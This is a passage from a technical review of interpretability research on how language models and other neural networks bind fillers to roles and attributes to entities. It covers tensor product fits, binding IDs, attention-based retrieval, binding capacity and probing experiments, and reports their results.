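A real tensor product can let us predict the vectors for combinations that were missing when DISCOVER was fitted, while a dictionary of unrelated pairs puts no constraint on them. Suppose *cats* as subject contributes (2, 1), *dogs* as subject contributes (1, 3), and *mice* as subject contributes (3, 4), which is the sum of the other two. As objects, *cats* contributes (0, 2) and *dogs* contributes (1, 1). If a single matrix turns subject vectors into object vectors, *mice* as object must contribute (0, 2) + (1, 1) = (1, 3), even if we never saw *mice*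 as an object.

McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted DISCOVER to lists that left out certain letter-position pairs, such as C in third place, and tested it on lists that included them. The network itself had trained on every combination. They compared the results with a demanding baseline, which assumes that a fit with no shared structure can still place every letter except those in held-out pairs. If a list has n held-out pairs, n letters remain for n places, so a random guess is right with probability 1/n!, or one time in six for three pairs.

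DISCOVER failed completely on the encoder made of random pairs once the lists contained held-out pairs, but it generalised well on an encoder built as a tensor product. The test can therefore distinguish between the two codes.

The tensor product mostly matched the behavior of trained networks, but often only after McCoy and colleagues changed the fitting procedure. They added a penalty that pushes whole dimensions of the filler and role vectors to zero, which makes it harder for the fit to treat each filler-role pair separately. The table gives the share of outputs that were entirely correct.

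| Network and task | Held-out pairs | Guessing | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, copying letters | 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| GRU, interleaving letters | 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Bottleneck transformer, interleaving letters | 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3, word lists | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 2, word lists | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1, word lists | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
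| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS, predicting the output of code | 2 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS, turning sentences into the passive | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same held-out pairs to choose the penalty strength. They then tested the fits on a separate set of held-out pairs. Even when a test item contained several of these pairs, the fits clearly beat guessing in every case except GPT-OSS on arithmetic and the ordinary transformer that interleaved letters.

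The word lists are the most convincing case. Each of the five words was in a position it had never occupied in the data used for the fit, yet the decoder recovered the whole list almost nine times out of ten. The penalty can't have created this result, because it changes the imitation but not the language model's activations or the decoder. The imitation could succeed only if the activations for new word-position pairs were predictable from those for pairs used in the fit.

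A failure to predict new role-filler pairs is harder to interpret, because it can happen even with a perfect tensor product. If the filler vectors are all linearly independent, the familiar pairs don't determine the new ones. The prediction for *mice* worked only because its subject vector was a sum of two others. DISCOVER may have done badly on arithmetic because there are only ten digits to learn from.

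Zhang and McCoy ran a similar test on the three embedding models. They held out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. The average R² was 0.973 on new sentences made from familiar noun-role pairs and 0.951 on sentences with a held-out pair. The decoder's accuracy with held-out pairs ranged from 82% to 100% on recurrent networks that copied or reversed digits.

Even so, networks often do badly on combinations missing from their training. In experiments by Kim and Linzen, which McCoy and colleagues cite, networks that had seen *hedgehog* only as a subject made many mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may arrange the vectors for familiar combinations into a regular pattern without giving the network a way to extend that pattern to new ones. The network's behaviour would then lack the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain,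 even though its representations of familiar combinations would be systematic.

### Replacing GPT-OSS's view of its input

The decoders for full stops were new networks, so they can't show what a language model does with its own activations. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on imitations of its own activations. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three kinds of sentence rewriting. They replaced the activations at all 25 layers for every token that the particular problem could affect. The model then had to write its answer using the imitations.

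The best role scheme assumed that each token's activation stores that token and all the earlier ones. A role in this scheme combines the stored token's place in the task with the place of the token whose activation stores it. In "The tall poet helped the spy", the activation at *poet* holds *tall* in the role "subject adjective, seen from the subject noun". The activation at *spy* holds the same word in the role "subject adjective, seen from the object noun". This lets *tall* affect the noun it describes differently from the other noun.

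GPT-OSS was almost as accurate with these roles as with its real activations. The largest drop was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic. These fits had much less freedom than those for simple sentences. The programming task had 3,771 roles, but each role vector had only 50 numbers, so the roles had to share most of their structure.

The researchers then edited individual bindings by subtracting the old role-filler pair's contribution from the real activation and adding the new pair's. In their example, the input is "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the edit changes the role of *clever* from subject adjective to object adjective. The model should then behave as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

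Edits like this produced the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average, across 31 types of edit with 100 examples each. In a task of putting sentences into the present tense, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98% of the time, and moving a whole relative clause worked 96%. In arithmetic, replacing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 98% of the time.

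McCoy and colleagues tested whether these edits change grammatical structure or only word order, using pairs of edits that move a word between the same two positions. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving *popular* from *tutor* to *librarian* takes it from fifth to eighth place. Moving it from *tutor* to *librarian* in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" makes the same change in position, but the two nouns have different grammatical roles there. If only word order mattered, the edit for either sentence would work on the other.

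The edits worked 94% to 100% of the time on the sentences they were made for. Swapped edits worked at most 7% of the time on sentences with phrases like "behind the tutor", but between 0% and 61% of the time on sentences with relative clauses. The model's activations therefore record grammatical roles, but for some constructions the edits for different roles are partly interchangeable.

These edits test a specific prediction, which patching a whole activation doesn't. They give less information about where the binding is, because the researchers changed every layer and every token that the role scheme implied. When they edited only the activations of the word in question, changing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. A word's identity seems to be stored mostly at its own position, while its role seems to be spread over the positions of other words,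 so an analysis of one token at a time could easily miss the role.

### The experimenter chooses the roles

This version of DISCOVER can't discover roles by itself. For each task, McCoy and colleagues wrote a program that assigned every token its role, and assigning some of these roles takes a good deal of analysis. In arithmetic, a role can be "the second digit, which is negated, in an expression that so far contains only +". Working out such a role isn't a linear operation on the words, so the fit is linear only after the roles have been assigned.

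If each role contained the entire sentence, DISCOVER could fit any activations by memorising one vector for each word in each sentence, and the fit would not be evidence of structure. The researchers' roles are far from that extreme, and their success isn't simply a result of having more of them. For syllogisms, the task-specific scheme beat one based on word order despite having fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956), but it had more roles in the other five tasks.

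A successful role scheme may also contain more information than the network does. For example, bidirectional roles can fit a network that only counts from the left, because the fit can assign the same vector to every role at the same distance from the left. McCoy and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to show that some tensor product fits, not to identify the right one. Soulos and colleagues had already developed a version that learns the roles in 2020.

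For the complicated sentences, a scheme based on word order fitted the activations at full stops much better than one based on syntax, in which a word's role was its path through the sentence's grammatical tree. The researchers suspected this was because their decoder had to write the words out in order, so they trained new decoders to produce the grammatical tree instead, but word order still fitted better.

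This is compatible with the results from GPT-OSS, where syntactic roles did slightly better than word order and the swapped edits mostly failed. The full stop may store the sentence as a sequence, while the activations at the words also record how the words relate. But someone who looked only at the full stop for a *cats*-as-subject feature might instead find a *cats*-as-second-word feature. The two features would be indistinguishable if every sentence began "The cats" or "The dogs". To tell them apart, some sentences would need an adjective before the noun.

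### Probes and patches from one fit

If an activation is a tensor product, one fit should be enough to derive the tools that researchers normally build separately. Zhang and McCoy derived linear probes the same way they derived their latents for pairs, except that a probe compares the unbound filler with every noun instead of one. Changing the unbinding vector turns a probe for the subject into a probe for the object.

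On sentence vectors from EmbeddingGemma, the derived probes identified the subject 100% of the time and the object 99.8% of the time, about the same as probes trained for the task. On sentence vectors from ModernBERT, the derived probes identified the subject 89.6% of the time, compared with 99.3% for a trained probe. Random guessing among the 77 nouns would be right 1.3% of the time.

Zhang and McCoy take this as a sign that probes for different roles draw on shared filler representations. But these fits could also have treated every role-filler pair separately, because they used filler vectors of at least 128 dimensions for only 82 words. A dictionary of unrelated pairs would have produced equally good probes. Their test with held-out nouns is better evidence for sharing.

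They also derived activation patches. The model reads "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and should continue with *actor*. Instead of copying an activation from a second run about a linguist, the derived patch computes the difference between the two runs' activations as

W vec((*linguist* − *actor*) ⊗ subject)

The researchers compared the two methods at every layer and token position in three language models. The effects on the output correlated at 0.9998 or higher, and the average difference was at most 0.0014 on a scale where 1 means that the patch fully restored the other answer. Changing the subject's contribution therefore has almost exactly the same effect as changing the whole activation. But since the role stays the same, the formula is the difference between two pair features, *linguist* as subject and *actor* as subject. The result supports the claim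 that the model uses an additive contribution from the subject, but does not show whether the feature for *linguist* as object is related to the one for *linguist* as subject.

### Shared structure in an Othello model

Researchers can also start with linear features already known to work and look for structure among them. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) did this with OthelloGPT, a transformer that earlier researchers had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data consisted of 20 million lists of moves, with no pictures or descriptions of a board, but linear probes can still recover the state of the board from the model's activations.

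Each of the board's 64 squares is empty, occupied by the player whose turn it is, or occupied by the opponent. If we call these three states colours, there are 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each combination of square and colour, and they identify a square's colour with 99% accuracy. The list alone doesn't show which directions concern the same square or the same colour.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe that has a vector rₛ for each square and a vector f꜀ for each colour. A linear map M turns the activation h into a table, and the score for colour c on square s is

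rₛᵀ M(h) f꜀

This probe also reached 99% accuracy, using 52 numbers for each square and two for each colour. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. Multiplying out the formula for a fixed square and colour gives an ordinary direction in activation space, and these directions closely matched the independently trained ones.

Only part of the saving in parameters comes from sharing between squares. A classifier that chooses among three colours depends only on the differences between their scores, so each square needs two directions, not three. This alone reduces the 192 directions to 128, with 128 × 512 = 65,536 parameters. Sharing between squares further reduces the count to 56,582.

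High probe accuracy isn't evidence of sharing either. In a control, Lee and colleagues replaced OthelloGPT's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each combination of square and colour, and their probe still reached 99% accuracy. When they used the factored probe to edit the board, the model predicted the right moves for the new board with almost no errors, but it also did so when they used ordinary linear probes. They chose the best edit strength for each test example, which makes both methods look better.

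The geometry of the square vectors is more informative. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares next to it on the board. Row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in their vectors' similarity, compared with 24% when the probe was trained on the random codes. The probe never received the layout of the board, so at least part of this pattern must come from OthelloGPT. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model computes tensor products or has separate parts for squares and colours. Withholding some combinations of square and colour, as in the experiments with word lists, would be a stronger test of whether the directions share their parts.

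### When the structure is there but a linear probe misses it

A tensor product can fit perfectly even when linear unbinding fails. Suppose a network stores the digits 3, 1 and 4 as 3 + 0.1 + 0.04 = 3.14, scaling each digit according to its position. This is a tensor product with one-number role vectors (1), (0.1) and (0.01). DISCOVER would fit it exactly and predict held-out combinations. But no linear probe could read the second digit, because that requires removing the 3 and then multiplying the remainder by ten.

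*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports a code that stores position in magnitude. Such codes are called onion representations because reading an inner item requires peeling off the outer ones. They are a counterexample to the idea that every feature has its own direction, but they are consistent with the idea that networks store fillers in roles.

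Zhang and McCoy found signs of something similar in one of their GRUs, which reversed lists of six digits. A trained linear probe identified the first digit only 58.7% of the time, and the probe derived from the tensor product did so 57.3% of the time. Yet when the GRU's decoder was given the fitted tensor product, it produced the whole list correctly 99.96% of the time, so the first digit was clearly in the vector and the decoder could recover it.

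The pattern across positions fits the onion picture. In the network that reversed lists, the probes got steadily better from the first digit, which the network writes last, to the sixth, which it writes first. In the GRU that copied lists, the first digit was the easiest to read and the last two were the hardest. The digits that the decoder writes first seem to be on the outside. Zhang and McCoy didn't test whether magnitude was responsible, and a weak contribution partly hidden by other variation could produce the same scores. In either case, a probe's failure at one position would be weak evidence that the binding is absent.

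### Networks that bind poorly

Some widely used networks do not reliably track bindings. CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, uses one network to turn an image into a vector and another to do the same for a caption. The inner product of the two vectors measures how well the image and caption match. For a picture of a red car and a blue dog, models of this kind score "a blue car and a red dog" almost as high as the correct caption, and sometimes higher. Strong models perform close to chance on ARO and Winoground, two benchmarks that test whether models can tell such captions apart.

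Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proves that vectors of modest length could in principle match every image to the right caption, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the failure. Part of the problem is training, which rewards a model for scoring the correct caption above wrong ones. Wrong captions usually come from unrelated images, so a model can reject them based on which words they contain.

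Lo calculates a limit on how much a model gains by learning which attributes go with which objects. Let π be the share of wrong captions that are the correct caption with its attributes swapped, and let π′ be the share that happen to contain the same words. Compared with a model that binds correctly, a model that ignores pairing has a loss that is higher by at most (π + π′) log 2 plus a term that becomes tiny when unrelated captions are easy to reject. If one wrong caption in 10,000 has the same words as the right one, the gain is at most about 0.00007, compared with a loss of log 2, or 0.69, for guessing between two captions. Similarly, the networks that put letters in alphabetical order had little use for the original order and mostly didn't rely on it.

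The text encoders retain some information about the pairing. Lo measured the distance between the vectors for a caption and its swapped version in 18 models. This distance limits how much better any image can match one caption than the other. The distance itself has a maximum, which depends on how close both captions are to a neutral one that lists the same words without pairing them. All 18 models separated the two captions, but only by 25% to 35% of the maximum. NegCLIP, whose training included captions with swapped words, had the highest figure.

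Better training would still leave a limit on nested structures. Lo analyses codes that bind each part to a role, add the parts, rescale the sum to length 1, and repeat this at every level. If each level combines two parts, swapping two items at the bottom of a structure with D levels changes its similarity to the original by 2/2ᴰ, which is 0.5 for two levels and 0.25 for three. In simulations with vectors of 512 numbers, the length CLIP uses, Lo treats a change as detectable above 0.44, so a swap would be detectable two levels down but not three. This limit applies only to codes built this way, and Lo points out that a system could avoid it by comparing structures part by part instead of through a single vector.

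## How do language models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity?

A language model given a text saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand can name the city Bob lives in. Its activations at *Bob* and *Thailand* are separate, so something must link them. The model can't have memorised this link in training because the pairing is new.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds a matching tag, called a binding ID, to both tokens. If e is the kth entity in the text and a is its attribute, the activations are

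entity: f(e) + b(k)  attribute: g(a) + d(k)

The vectors f(e) and g(a) represent the content, while b(k) and d(k) represent the tag. The two tag vectors can differ, so the tokens share the number k rather than a vector. To answer a question about Bob, the model would find Bob's number and retrieve the attribute with the same number.

### Exchanging the tags

Feng and Steinhardt tested how LLaMA-30B does this, using texts that linked two people to two countries. When they replaced the activation at the first country with one from another text, the model gave the new country for the first person and the usual answer for the second. When they changed the position information as if the two people had traded places, the answers barely changed, so the model wasn't just pairing nearby tokens.

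The next experiment tested whether the tags are additive. Only the difference between two tags can be measured, not a single tag, because adding a constant vector to every tag and subtracting it from every country's vector would give the same activations. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average at the first. The countries themselves average out, which leaves d(2) − d(1). Adding this vector to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

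| Tags exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and people | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. A model guessing between the two countries would score about 0.5, so scores near zero mean that the model switched to the other person's country. The last row is even better evidence, because making both edits would not have restored the right answers if the edits had merely damaged the activations.

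Because these averages work, the first tag must be nearly the same from one text to the next, and so must the second. The tags also partly carry over between tasks. In lists with three pairs, accuracy was 0.88 with tags estimated from the same task, 0.71 with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 0.30 with no tags. So at least in short lists, an SAE could in principle learn a latent for "belongs to the second pair".

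The tags that link entities to their attributes occupy a continuous region rather than forming a fixed set, and the distance between two tags determines whether the model can distinguish them. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between the tags of two entity-attribute pairs, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added mixtures of the original tags. Accuracy recovered if the new tags were far apart but stayed near 50% if they were close together. Even mixtures with negative weights worked.

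Every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model studied used binding IDs, and the interventions worked better in larger models. In one question-answering task, however, the model bound the attribute to the entity directly.

### The tags are in order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tags linking entities to attributes mostly encode order of appearance. They gave Llama2-7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes, with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and so on, then asked about one box. They collected the activations at the box's letter in the question and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which they varied most. At layer 8, one direction sorted the boxes by their order in the list.

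Moving the activation for Box Z along this direction changed the model's answer. In one example, the objects were, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. One step changed the answer from coffee to stone, and two steps changed it to map. Three steps gave map again instead of coat, and four to six steps gave string, watch and meat. Dai and colleagues explain the repeats and gaps by saying that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can stay within a range or jump over one.

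This is compatible with the result about positions. Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations after the model had computed them, so a tag that recorded the original order would have moved with its token.

### The multiplication happens at retrieval

So far the code is only a sum of content and tag. The multiplication happens when an attention head retrieves an attribute, which it does in three steps.

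1. It multiplies the activation x at the current position by a matrix to get a query, W_Q x. It also multiplies the activation y at each earlier position by two other matrices to get a key, W_K y, and a value, W_V y.
2. It scores each earlier position by the inner product (W_Q x) · (W_K y), usually scaled by a constant. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It adds up the values, multiplied by these weights, and writes the result at the current position.

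The score in step 2 is a product of two activations. If x is content c plus tag t, and y is content a plus tag s, the score is

cᵀMa + cᵀMs + tᵀMa + tᵀMs, where M = W_QᵀW_K

A head that binds by tags makes the last term, which compares the two tags, much more important than the others.

For example, suppose an activation has four numbers, two for content followed by two for the tag. Let the content of *France* be (2, 1) and that of *Thailand* be (1, 3), and let the first tag be (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). The activation at *France* is then (2, 1, 1, 0), and the one at *Thailand* is (1, 3, 0, 1). The question is about Bob, and an earlier head has already copied Bob's tag, (0, 1), to the last token. The activation there is (5, 2, 0, 1), where (5, 2) is unrelated content.

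Suppose the query matrix keeps only the tag and multiplies it by 4, the key matrix keeps only the tag, and the value matrix keeps only the content. The query is then (0, 4) and the keys are (1, 0) for *France* and (0, 1) for *Thailand*. The scores are 0 and 4, and the softmax turns them into weights of 0.018 and 0.982. The head's output is

0.018 × (2, 1) + 0.982 × (1, 3) ≈ (1.02, 2.96)

which is very close to *Thailand*. If we exchange the tags on the countries, the same query retrieves *France*. If we also exchange the tags on the people, the query becomes (4, 0) and retrieves *Thailand* again, as in Feng and Steinhardt's table.

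A linear probe couldn't detect whether the tags in two activations match, even if it received both activations side by side, for the same reason that it couldn't match the tags on coloured shapes within one activation. The inner product can detect a match because it multiplies the tags.

This retrieval is closely related to unbinding a tensor product. Without the softmax, the head's output would be

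Σ valueⱼ (keyⱼ · query) = (Σ valueⱼ ⊗ keyⱼ) query

The expression in brackets is a TPR with countries as fillers and tags as roles. In the example, it is the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 3]], and multiplying it by Bob's tag (0, 1) gives (1, 3), or *Thailand*. But the model never has to store this matrix in an activation. The fillers and tags stay at separate positions until the model combines them to answer a question.

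### Pointers and addresses

Feng and Steinhardt only speculated that attention compares the tags. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account, based on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. In the retrieval pattern, which the paper calls a lookback, the model puts one copy of a tag next to the information it may need later, as an address, and another copy at the token that will need the information, as a pointer. The pointer forms the attention query, and the address forms the key.

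Llama-3-70B retrieves the drink in two lookbacks. The first uses the order numbers of the character and the container to find the drink's order number. The second uses that number to retrieve the drink itself.

Prakash and colleagues used a patching experiment to distinguish a drink's position in a story from the drink itself. The original story mentioned beer and then coffee, and the correct answer was coffee. A second story reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, and the correct answer was tea, the first drink. When they copied the last token's activation from the second story into the original beyond layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the activation there contained the drink. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer to both stories. At those layers, the activation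 must have contained something like "the first drink". An SAE latent for *tea* would not have been active yet, even though the model had already determined which drink to retrieve.

They suggest that models learn this strategy because they process a text before the question appears. Storing addresses next to useful information takes less computation than answering every possible question in advance.

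### What happens after a swap

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied what happens when a binding changes. Their texts put a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, then swapped the contents of R and S. A model could update its record of the boxes immediately after the swap, or it could keep the original record and apply the swap only when answering a question.

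In Gemma 2 9B, the evidence favours the second strategy. Information about the sock went directly from the word's original position to the answer, without passing through an updated record for Box R. Patching activations just after the swap also had a weaker effect than patching them just before the answer. Of the model's 672 attention heads, 38 were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. Reading the activation at *sock* would therefore reveal its original tag, which no longer indicates where the sock is.

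Oh and Demberg also tested whether the heads that choose the position do so by matching tags. They estimated how queries and keys differ between one tag and another, then shifted the queries, the keys or both. If the heads match tags, shifting only one should redirect attention, but when both are shifted, the effects should cancel out. The table shows the average change in the log ratio of attention to the new pair versus the original pair.

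| Model | Queries shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted | Random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Gemma 2 9B matched the prediction well. Shifting the queries multiplied the ratio by about 14, and shifting the keys as well removed the effect. Gemma 3 12B showed a weak version of the same pattern. In the Llama models, shifting the queries did little, and the two shifts did not cancel.

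The Llama models may still use the query to retrieve objects. Llama 3.1 8B answered 99% of the questions correctly, which would be impossible if its heads attended to the same box for every question. Oh and Demberg warn that averaging can miss tags that the model stores nonlinearly or spreads over several subspaces. So there is direct evidence of tag matching in one model, and weaker or incomplete evidence in the other three.

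### Position, word or pointer

Most of these experiments used two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 pairs and found that the order of the pairs is often not enough to retrieve the answer. They studied nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found three ways the models retrieve an answer.

- Positional retrieval finds the answer by the number of its clause.
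- Lexical retrieval finds the answer by the word it goes with, such as *Tim* for *tea* in "Tim loves tea".
- Reflexive retrieval uses a pointer to the answer's own token, which an earlier step has already found.

Reflexive retrieval is useful because tokens can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at *Tim* can't include information about *tea*, which comes later, though the activation at *tea* can include information about *Tim*. So when asked "Who loves tea?", the model can't find *Tim* by searching for a token with information about *tea*.

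To separate the three kinds of retrieval, the researchers used pairs of texts for which each kind predicts a different answer. The original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about Tim. The other is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. The researchers copied the last token's activation from the second text into the original, at a layer just before retrieval. If the activation carries Ann's position (2), the model should answer *jam*, Joe's favourite in the original. If it carries her name, the model should answer *ale*, and if it carries a pointer to *pie*, it should answer *pie*.

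With 20 clauses, the model relied almost entirely on position to answer questions about the beginning and end of the list, but position accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There, the model often chose an item from a nearby clause, so the position signal was still present but imprecise. Lexical retrieval mattered most when the answer was the last item in its clause, and reflexive retrieval mattered most when it was the first.

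A pointer to *pie* is hard to distinguish from the answer *pie*, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran another test in which the second text's answer was *cod*, a word missing from the original. Copying the activation at the layer before retrieval did not make the model answer *cod*, but copying it one layer later did. The earlier activation must therefore have held a pointer with no target in the original text.

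They then fitted a formula for the score of the item in clause i:

Yᵢ = w · N(i; p, σ²) + (a bonus if i is the lexical clause) + (a bonus if i is the reflexive clause)

Here N is a bell curve centred on p, the clause that position indicates, and its width σ depends on p. For Gemma 2 2B, this formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that always picked clause p scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by one that gave every item the same probability.

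### How many bindings fit

Because positions blur, tags probably become harder to tell apart as a list grows. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many bindings a model can hold by giving it K assignments, some distracting text, and a question about one assignment. The paper defines capacity as the value of K at which recall falls halfway from its level for a single assignment to chance. Among 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size increased capacity by about 77%.

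The fit explains 73% of the variation and rests on only four model families. A coarser measurement on models of up to 12 billion parameters gave capacities from 3 to at least 24. Capacity doesn't depend on size alone, since it stayed between 3 and 6 in the Pythia family from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5 with 3 billion reached the test's limit of 24. Crowded tags may explain the limits, but Ravulapalli and Chadha say that their measurements of the models' geometry don't establish a mechanism.

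### A grid of entities and relations

One number per entity is not enough if each entity has several attributes. If Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, the model has to record which person each city belongs to and how the city relates to that person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B represent this information as a grid indexed by entity and relation. They fitted a linear map from the activation at each attribute to two numbers, the entity's place in the text and the relation's. Between two and five dimensions of the activation were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly. In a two-dimensional plot, attributes of the same entity lined up in one direction and attributes with the same relation lined up in another.

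They then moved the activation at an attribute such as *Berlin* to 10,000 points spread over this plane. *Berlin* got its highest score as the answer when its activation was in the cell for Jose and current residence, and the score fell smoothly as the activation moved away. Shifting the relation number in the question made the model favour the answer for the next relation. Disturbing the activations within the plane lowered accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions had little or no effect.

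The coordinates reflect meaning as well as counting, since relations with similar meanings, such as two ways of saying that someone has a job, had similar positions in the subspace. The grid also shifts between topics. A map fitted to texts about one topic often did badly on another, but predictions improved when the average difference between the two topics for the same cell was added to the activations. This shows that the grids are related in a regular way, but not that a single map works for every topic. Monitoring methods such as propositional probes, which extract facts like "the CEO lives in Canada" from activations, also rely on a binding subspace.

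### Slots for the current and previous entity

In all these accounts, each attribute's token mainly encodes its own binding, but the full stops in Qwen3-32B also encoded the previous character's trait. Bogdan and Lindsey found this with a multi-slot probe, which learns which directions to use for each entity. The probe predicts the trait of entity e from an activation h in three steps.

1. K linear classifiers, called slots, each compute a score for every trait, zₖ = Wₖᵀh.
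2. A router for entity e decides how much to rely on each slot, using the weights α = softmax(Rₑᵀh).
3. The probe adds up the slots' scores with these weights, Σ αₖzₖ, and turns the total into probabilities.

All entities share the same slots, and training adjusts the slots and routers together. In Qwen3-32B, one slot specialised in the entity the text was describing and another in the entity before it.

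The probe had to predict the traits of all the characters so far, and its accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. These numbers are about what we should expect if two slots cover the current and previous characters. With eight characters and 15 traits, a probe that always identified the current character's trait and guessed the rest would score about 27%. One that also identified the previous character's would score about 46%.

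Patching showed that the model uses the two slots differently. Suppose the text says "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." For the question "Who came after Alice?", replacing the activations at Bob's tokens changed the answer, so the model uses the information about Alice stored there. Steering the previous-entity slot towards a trait that conflicts with Bob's also made the model more likely to report a conflict between neighbours. This happened when the researchers changed the input to the MLP layers, but not when they changed the attention keys and values. So not every comparison between entities happens in the query-key product. An MLP can combine two facts after attention has brought them to the same position.

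But changing the copy of Alice's trait on Bob's tokens had almost no effect on the answers to "Is anyone tall?" or "What is the tall character's name?" Changing Alice's own tokens did change the answers. A probe can read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens, and the model uses that copy for some purposes, but not to recall who has the trait. Evidence that a model uses a binding should therefore specify which kind of question the model uses it to answer.

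Bogdan and Lindsey then tested models on sentences that seem to require two bindings at a single token: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at identifying who prepared or consumed which item, and larger open models also made many mistakes. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did well even on the difficult version. These two models might store both bindings at the word *food* or move one to the next token, but the experiment can't show which.

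### How training produces these mechanisms

Transformers have no built-in operation for binding, so they have to learn one. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters to find the value of a variable in a 17-line program. To find z, for example, the model might have to follow the chain b = 8, q = b and z = q while ignoring irrelevant assignments. Chains were up to four assignments long.

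Training had three phases. The model first learned to answer with some number and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to choose numbers from the first two lines, which raised its accuracy to 56% because long chains often start there. Finally, it learned to follow the chains and was right more than 99% of the time.

To see how the trained model did this, Wu and colleagues changed the 8 to another number and traced the effects. Attention heads carried the number from "8" to the *b* in q = b, then to the *q* in z = q, and finally to the answer. An activation at *q* can therefore contain the value 8, which would be easier to detect with an SAE than an arbitrary tag. The trained model also still used the early shortcut. When the number was on the first line of a program with a longer chain, the model usually moved it straight to the end of the program at layer 1.

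The kind of training data affects whether tags develop. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on sequences of arbitrary tokens structured like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is *tall*. Exchanging the tags changed the answer to the other attribute 100% of the time when any token could be an entity or an attribute, 44% when every token had a fixed role in training, and 23% when there were only five tokens.

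Surprisingly, a network without attention also reached 100%, so binding IDs don't require products of queries and keys. The network received the whole sequence as one long vector, which let its ordinary nonlinear units compare tags directly, but Li and Webb don't know how it solves the task. In a transformer, however, only attention can move information between positions, so some attention head has to bring the relevant facts together.

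### What sparse features could show

Suppose an SAE has learned a latent for the second tag, and it is active at both *Bob* and *Thailand*. Its label might be "second item in a list", which would be accurate, but a reader couldn't infer from the label alone that Bob lives in Thailand. The reader would also have to notice that the same latent is active at both positions, and know that the model retrieves attributes by matching this tag. If entity and attribute tags use different vectors, the reader may have to match two latents instead of one.

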